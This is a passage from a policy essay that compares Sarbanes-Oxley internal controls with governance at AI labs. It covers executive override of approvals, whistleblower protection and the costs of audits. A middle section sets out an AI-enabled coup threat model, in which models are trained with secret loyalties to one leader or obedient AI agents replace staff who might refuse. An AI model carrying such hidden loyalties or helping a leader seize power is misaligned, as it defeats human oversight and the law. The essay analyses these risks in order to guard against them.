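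A recent government case shows what can happen to access controls when senior leaders back a request for access. In January 2025 the president ordered federal agency heads to give the new US DOGE Service, a team charged with making government more efficient, full and prompt access to unclassified systems. Two members of the Treasury's own DOGE team then got access to systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes payments for most of the federal government. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) calls them employee A and employee B.

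Employee B had an account of their own, with this access:

| System | What employee B could do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Read a copy of the source code | January 28 |
| Payment Automation Manager | View, copy and print data; read a copy of the source code | January 31 |
| Secure Payment System | The same, plus create, change and delete data until February 1 | January 31 |
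| Central Accounting Reporting System | View, copy and print data, but no personal information | February 3 |

The bureau gave employee B the power to change data by mistake. Treasury officials said that the requester had amended the request several times and that its last entry for the Secure Payment System was for write access, which confused the administrator. The bureau corrected the error within a day. Employee B didn't use the system in that time, and GAO found no evidence of changes to the data. The bureau removed all of employee B's access on February 6, the day employee B resigned.

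On January 30, employee B broke the bureau's security rules by e-mailing an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at another agency without approval. The file held names and payment amounts for more than 350 people. The bureau's software didn't block the e-mail because the bureau had set it up mainly to catch personal data sent outside the government. Officials found the e-mail only when they examined the laptop after employee B left.

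The bureau had also given employee B access to the systems without a signature on its security rules and without the required training. Its policy allowed 60 days to finish that training, and employee B was at the Treasury for 16 days. GAO assessed 14 controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented five.

GAO doesn't report that anyone ordered the bureau to skip a control. It attributes the lapses to no one checking that the access granted matched the access approved, and to security staff assuming that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed the rules. The case is therefore weak evidence of deliberate override. It is better evidence that a well-connected newcomer can get through all the small gaps in a procedure within two weeks.

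Employee A's access is more instructive for an AI lab. Employee A had no account, but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show the data. The Treasury also delegated to employee A the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the bureau. The logs recorded the staff who opened the systems, so the bureau can't produce a full list of what employee A saw. The file that employee B e-mailed also came from a bureau employee, at employee A's request.

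An executive at a lab could likewise have no formal access to model weights but ask an engineer to fetch them. The lab should make the engineer enter the executive's name and request before the system responds. GAO's findings on who had access to what are preliminary, and the agency plans a second report.

### Chief executives who control the approvers

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Founders with a majority can replace directors who refuse a launch. At other companies, the chief executive may strongly influence who gives advice. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's leadership at the time appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who had no protection against removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive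 but relied on this group for its information.

Formal power over the chief executive may not be enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff and investors objected, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a safety board to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but wanted a process that people reliably followed. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam relays an account in *The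 New Yorker* that OpenAI had advised against the India test. A review board can do little to prevent a release if a partner already has the model and can deploy it alone.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered no. Altman defended himself on the stand as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati now runs a lab that competes with OpenAI, and Musk owns another.

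Whoever is right, a lab can easily prevent this sort of dispute. An exemption should take effect only when the lawyer who grants it enters it in the approval system, so that nobody has to take the chief executive's word for what the lawyers think.

### Secret use of powerful models

In finance, an executive who overrides the controls is usually trying to make the company look better than it is. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of a much worse abuse, in which a few leaders of a lab or a government could use advanced AI to seize power illegally.

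The paper starts from the fact that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may not try. If AI systems could do most of their work, the leader would need far fewer people to agree. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader rather than the law, systems with secret loyalties trained into them, and a small group with exclusive access to AI capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches a similar scenario, in which one executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends.

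The same logic applies on a smaller scale to approvals. The invented lab needs at least six people to carry out a training run. Suppose the chief executive orders an improper run and each of the six has an 80 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all six comply is 26 percent. If AI agents that always obey take over four of the jobs, the chance rises to 64 percent. HealthSouth, where fifteen former executives and employees pleaded guilty, is a reason to think that even 26 percent is too low, since people take their cue from colleagues.

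There are good objections to the coup scenario. A lab controls no army, so its leaders would need to use a very capable model to gain command of armed people, or of armed machines that somebody else owns. Rival labs may have models nearly as good, which could help a government defend itself. A plot that used a large share of a cluster would be visible to many employees. No one has tried such a coup, so every estimate of its likelihood is guesswork.

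Davidson and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that militaries and governments will themselves adopt AI, perhaps from the same few suppliers, so a hidden loyalty could spread to systems the lab doesn't own. The objection about rivals is weaker when there is less competition, and would fail if one lab got far ahead. The remedies carry their own risk, because giving a government privileged access to a lab's models to restrain the lab's chief executive shifts power to that government. Davidson and colleagues also consider heads of state as possible culprits, and favour sharing access and information among several parties.

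Change management covers only part of this danger. Training a secret loyalty into a model requires a training run, so the controls on data and code apply. An executive who uses an existing model for a bad purpose doesn't change the model, so no change ticket is required. To cover that case, the lab would need to log what its leaders ask of unreleased models, have people outside the chief executive's control read those logs, and require a second approval before anyone gets a version without safeguards.

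### Which safeguards survive a bad chief executive

Most of the Act's safeguards could have a counterpart at an AI lab, but they differ greatly in how much they depend on the chief executive's cooperation.

| Safeguard | If the chief executive is honest | If the chief executive is the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee with a veto | Catches poor decisions | Works only with its own sources of information and secure seats |
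| Certification by a named executive | Makes someone check | Weak; it mainly helps to assign blame later |
| Approvers whom the chief executive can't dismiss | Makes refusal easier | Works if no run or release can start without them |
| Automatic notice of overrides to an outsider | Discourages shortcuts | Works if nobody at the lab can switch it off and the outsider can act |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings out problems that managers missed | Works if someone sees the misconduct and is willing to report it |

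Certification by the chief executive is the weakest safeguard. Having to sign a false certification won't deter a chief executive who is prepared to misuse a dangerous model. It would help more if the heads of security and evaluation certified separately to the board, because the chief executive would then have to persuade two other people to lie.

A committee with a veto needs its own staff and access to the logs. Even then, a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the committee's members at the next election of directors, or call an election early. To prevent this, the founder would have to give up the power to remove committee members in a way the founder can't later reverse alone.

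For the approvers, Caputo suggests borrowing protections from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve: protection against dismissal, appointments that the board must ratify, and funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He admits that this would slow the company down. Executives could still pressure an approver they can't fire, for example by moving them to a dull project or holding back a bonus, so the board should decide those matters too. Executives could also ignore the approver, so the cluster must reject any frontier job that lacks the approver's digital signature. The chief executive must not be able to order an administrator to remove that requirement quietly.

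Automatic notice to an outside body is useful because it doesn't depend on any employee's courage. The lab's software could send the body a message whenever somebody bypasses an approval, changes the list of approvers or switches off a log. A chief executive could order staff to disable these messages, so the software should also send a routine signed message every hour, and the outside body should treat a missing one as an alarm. The body could be a regulator or one of the outside assessors that some labs now admit, but it needs the right to demand an explanation and staff on duty at all hours to read the messages. Automatic notice can't reveal misuse that doesn't involve bypassing or changing a control.

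People have to cover that gap, but American law has not protected them well. The usual whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

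California's SB 53 fills some of the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. This exception is one of the few provisions in the AI laws written to deal with wrongdoing by a company's own leaders.

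Its limits matter most in that same case. An engineer who launches training runs but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify for protection. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that follows its chief executive's instructions to help him or her take power is under human oversight and control, so it may fall outside this definition. An employee who reported such a plan might have to show that the lab had broken its own published framework, or rely on older laws that protect people who report crimes.

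The list of protected recipients also leaves out independent evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows why that could matter. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes their side. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither can colleagues who have to decide whether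 to answer an evaluator's questions. A lab could remove much of the doubt by naming the evaluators in its policy and stating what employees may tell them without asking first.

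## What Sarbanes-Oxley achieved and what it cost

Researchers have studied section 404 for two decades and still disagree about whether it works. Its supporters make three claims: that reports on controls warn investors of trouble, that auditing the controls makes accounts more accurate, and that the benefits exceed the costs. The evidence is weakest for the first, and the third depends heavily on which costs and benefits researchers count.

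### Warnings that came too late

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. Most restatements caused by weak controls come without an earlier report of the weakness, so control reports don't work well as warnings. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated and had weak controls at the time of the error. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share declined over time. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a later study in which 34 percent of restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls beforehand.

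The figures are lower if the report must identify the right problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a House subcommittee that only 8 to 26 percent of control reports issued before a serious restatement named an accounting issue that later led to the restatement. The range comes from a Center for Audit Quality study covering 2013 to 2022. Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre and wants fewer companies to be required to have the audit, concluded that the reports work more like post-mortems.

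All these studies start with restatements, so they leave out companies that fixed a weakness before anything went wrong. They also don't count false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies will restate, and 10 of those 30 have reported a weakness, as have 50 of the other 970. A company that reported a weakness then has a 17 percent chance of restating, against 2 percent for one that didn't. The warning would be useful to investors, but two-thirds of the restatements would still come from companies with clean reports. The actual evidence conflicts. GAO cites research that links reported weaknesses to restatements, but also the Center for Audit Quality's conclusion that adverse reports don't predict them.

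Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were larger, paid their auditors more for other services, or needed outside capital. AI labs that depend on investors to fund their next training run would face the same pressure not to report weaknesses as companies that need outside capital.

Companies that reported control weaknesses honestly also fared worse after a restatement. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a second study by Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, of 659 companies that restated between 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported weaknesses in advance. Those companies were about 6 percent more likely than the others to face SEC action and 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace top managers. The researchers adjusted for the size of the misstatement, but the companies that gave warning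 may have had worse problems in other ways. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

An AI law could easily create the same incentive not to report weaknesses. If a lab reported that one administrator could copy its weights, and the weights were then stolen, the report would be the prosecutors' best evidence against the lab. A regulator could counter this incentive by reducing the penalty for weaknesses that a lab reports promptly and is fixing, and increasing it for those the lab conceals.

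### Whether control audits improve the accounts

SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, show no consistent advantage for companies with audited controls. On average, 2.5 percent of small exempt companies had a material restatement each year, against 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies, whose auditors had to attest to their controls. The rate was 1.5 percent for the largest companies and 4 percent for emerging growth companies, which are exempt. But the largest companies can afford better accountants and emerging growth companies are younger, so the audit may not explain the difference between those two groups.

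A fairer comparison uses companies near the $75 million float threshold, since a company just above it should resemble one just below. Jenny McCallen and three colleagues made this comparison for companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They found no evidence that attestation reduced restatements or improved the quality of the accounts. Companies without attestation disclosed more weaknesses, and those disclosures were no less informative about later restatements.

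Cunningham notes that some companies stay under the threshold by paying out cash or by borrowing instead of issuing shares, so the two groups may be less alike than they look. He also cites a 2010 study of companies around the same threshold, which found fewer signs of manipulated earnings among those that had the audit. Neither comparison shows what the audit does for a company worth $100 billion.

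*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines whether companies told the truth about their controls. According to a summary by freewritings.law (2018), Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that 9.3 percent of exempt companies reporting effective controls had ineffective ones, and that attestation lowers the rate to 5.8 percent. This result and McCallen's could both be right, because a company can describe its controls more honestly without producing more accurate accounts. The estimate depends on identifying suspected cases that the companies never admitted.

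The total number of restatements can't settle the question either. Cunningham pointed to a 10 percent rise in 2024, to 479, as a sign that errors persist, but the number then fell 18 percent in 2025 (Hood, 2026, *Financial restatements drop 18%*). A rise can mean worse accounting or better detection, and the Act's attestation rules didn't change between those two years.

### Evidence on IT controls

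Studies of IT weaknesses are more relevant to change management. *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (Li, Peters and colleagues, 2010) tested whether companies with weak IT controls also made worse earnings forecasts. Managers base forecasts partly on figures from the same systems that produce the accounts, so unreliable systems should lead to worse forecasts.

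The sample had 3,025 company-years from 2004 to 2006, of which only 40 involved a reported IT weakness. In those 40, managers' forecasts missed actual earnings by an average of 4.1 percent of the share price, compared with 1.6 percent for companies with other kinds of weakness and 0.9 percent for those with none.

The version of the study published in 2012 covered forecasts through 2008. According to the publication CFO, forecast errors averaged 3.6 percent at companies with IT weaknesses and 1.2 percent at companies with no weaknesses of any kind. More than half of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for company size, profitability, volatile earnings and other factors.

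The remaining difference may have another cause. In the earlier sample, 37.5 percent of the companies with IT weaknesses were losing money, compared with 8 percent of those with effective controls. Only 55 percent of the companies with IT weaknesses used a Big Four auditor, compared with 93 percent of the others. A badly run company may have both poor IT controls and unpredictable earnings, and statistical adjustments can't remove every such difference.

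The link was strongest for weaknesses in data processing, a category in which Li and colleagues included poor management of program changes. This is some evidence that change management helps prevent mistakes, but it offers little evidence on whether it stops malicious insiders, who can steal data or plant a back door without making the company's earnings forecasts less accurate.

Kim, Richardson and Watson's *IT Does Matter* (2018) adds that IT weaknesses take longer to fix than other weaknesses. Companies with IT weaknesses also restate their accounts more often, pay higher audit fees and are more likely to lose executives. These are associations too, but the slow repairs are a practical reason for a lab to build controls before it needs them. Requiring approval before every launch is easier when a cluster is new than after hundreds of researchers have built their work around starting jobs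 freely.

### What companies pay

Nobody knows exactly what section 404 costs, because auditors charge one fee for the accounts and the controls together, and companies also use much of their compliance software for other purposes. GAO therefore examined how audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption.

| Cost | Companies | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years of the Act | Larger; smaller | Average of $7.3 million; $1.5 million | Cunningham |
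| Audit fees, year before attestation | 98 companies, 2019–2023 | Median rise of $80,000 | GAO |
| Audit fees, first year of attestation | The same | Median rise of $219,000, or 13 percent | GAO |
| Audit fees, following year | The same | Median rise of $47,000 | GAO |
| Internal compliance, each year | One location; ten or more | Average of $700,000; $1.6 million | GAO |
| Internal compliance, each year | Revenue of $1–10 billion; above $10 billion | Average of $1–1.3 million; $1.8 million | GAO |

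The internal cost figures come from a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti. Neither that survey nor GAO's sample represents all public companies, and costs vary widely. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told the same House subcommittee as Cunningham that financial regulation also has important indirect costs, which may not depend on a company's size. Cunningham cites research finding that companies cut research and development before and after they became subject to the audit, without any improvement in their reporting. A lab could have the same problem if its best evaluators spent their time preparing documents for auditors.

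In the most direct comparison of costs and benefits, Ge and colleagues estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But companies that misreported their controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they left the weaknesses unfixed. Their share prices also fell by a total of $935 million, later than they otherwise would have. The $935 million shouldn't simply be added to the $719 million, because a delayed fall mostly shifts losses from investors who sell early to those who buy from them.

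Their calculation seems to favour the audit, but it counts only the audit fees that exempt companies saved, not their savings on internal costs. McCallen and colleagues estimate that attestation raised audit fees by 50 percent and general overheads by 25 percent. The second figure looks too high, because a company with $20 million of overheads would pay another $5 million a year, several times the averages in Protiviti's survey. But even a much smaller internal cost could reverse the result.

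### The change of standard in 2007

The PCAOB issued its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in 2004. Critics found it too prescriptive, complex and expensive, especially for small companies. In 2007 the board replaced it with Auditing Standard No. 5, since renumbered AS 2201, and dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. SEC (2007) gave managers matching guidance on a "top-down, risk-based evaluation" of their own controls.

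At the subscription company, an auditor working top-down would start with the accounts and look for places where a large error could arise. All the company's revenue passes through one program, so the auditor would test changes to that program thoroughly. A program that tracks office supplies might need no testing at all, even if its change tickets were disorganized. An auditor who worked from a long list of controls could spend as much time on the office supplies program as on the revenue program.

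A new regime can easily end up with a long list of controls, because nobody yet knows which ones matter most and an auditor who expects an inspection is safer with too many documents than too few. The first auditors of AI labs will be in this position when Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

The new standard didn't cut costs as quickly as regulators had hoped. SEC chairman Christopher Cox assured a House committee that costs for small companies would fall, Accounting Today reported, but McCallen and colleagues found no immediate drop. The extra cost of attestation shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its early level in 2011, after regulators grew concerned that companies and auditors had become less attentive to controls. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Dey and Sullivan (2012) found that small companies still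 paid proportionately more under the revised standard.

Inspections may affect auditors' workload as much as the text of the standard does. An audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing one company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's evolving demands. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. If an AI regulator wants auditors to concentrate on the largest risks, its inspectors will have to accept less documentation for small risks.

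### The argument over exemptions

The SEC was still holding meetings on November 9, 2026 about its proposal to limit attestation to large companies with at least five years of reporting. In June 2025, a House subcommittee considered a draft bill that would have exempted more low-revenue companies.

Supporters of relief from the audit argue that it discourages companies from listing. According to Ho (2025), Ann Wagner, who chaired the subcommittee, said the audit could cost a small company more than $1 million a year. Cunningham points out that the number of public companies has fallen from about 6,500 to 4,000 since the Act, though he accepts that private credit and mergers contributed. He thinks the case for relief is strongest for young biotechnology companies, which have little revenue to misstate and need the money for research.

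Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that the evidence linking compliance costs to the number of listings is mixed at best (Georgiev 2026). He calculates that about 1,600 companies would lose their attestation, a 58 percent reduction. One is GE Vernova, which had about $38 billion in revenue in 2025 but would become exempt because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago.

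His example shows why age is a poor measure of risk. A new AI lab could train a dangerous model long before it has been publicly traded for five years, so an exemption from model audits should depend on what its models can do and how much computing power it uses.

### What differs at an AI lab

A company that overstates its revenue can publish corrected figures, though investors who traded at the wrong price may never recover their money. A lab has no equivalent remedy once its weights are stolen or once others have copied weights it published.

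Finding a third of weaknesses in advance and many of the rest afterwards may therefore be tolerable for financial accounts, but not for model weights. A lab should put more effort into preventive controls and less into annual reports.

Irreversible harm also justifies more delay. Holding the hypothetical 20,000-chip run for a week would cost about $6.7 million in idle hardware. That would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of a theft that does $10 billion of damage by more than about 1 in 1,500. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the damage figure is a guess.

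Researchers won't have better statistics soon, because labs make so few large decisions. Suppose stricter approvals reduced the share of bad frontier launches from 9.3 to 5.8 percent, the same improvement that Ge and colleagues estimated for control reports. Detecting that difference with the usual statistical test 80 percent of the time would require about 900 launches under each system. Ten labs that each made five launches a year would take 36 years to reach that total of 1,800. Researchers still disagree about section 404, even though they had thousands of companies to compare.

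Regulators will have to rely more on other evidence, such as near misses, planted faults and records of routine changes. Labs would need to share this evidence in a common format, and they would be more willing to do so if regulators didn't punish them for being candid.

Fixed costs are also a heavier burden for smaller companies. At the averages in Protiviti's survey, a company with $1 billion in revenue might spend 0.1 percent of it on internal compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend about 0.009 percent. The gap could be wider in AI. If every lab needed $2 million a year for independent log reviewers, permission administrators and auditors, training costs would rise by 0.7 percent for a lab that makes five $58 million runs a year. They would rise by about 35 percent for a lab that makes one $5.8 million run.

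Large labs could therefore afford to follow rules that drive smaller competitors out, and might even welcome such rules. Fewer competitors would make it harder to restrain a lab whose leaders misuse its models. Exempting all small labs isn't a good answer, because a thief can do as much harm with a dangerous model from a small lab as with one from a large lab. Governments could instead pay for shared auditors and free approval software, and require the full procedure only for runs and models above a set level of risk.
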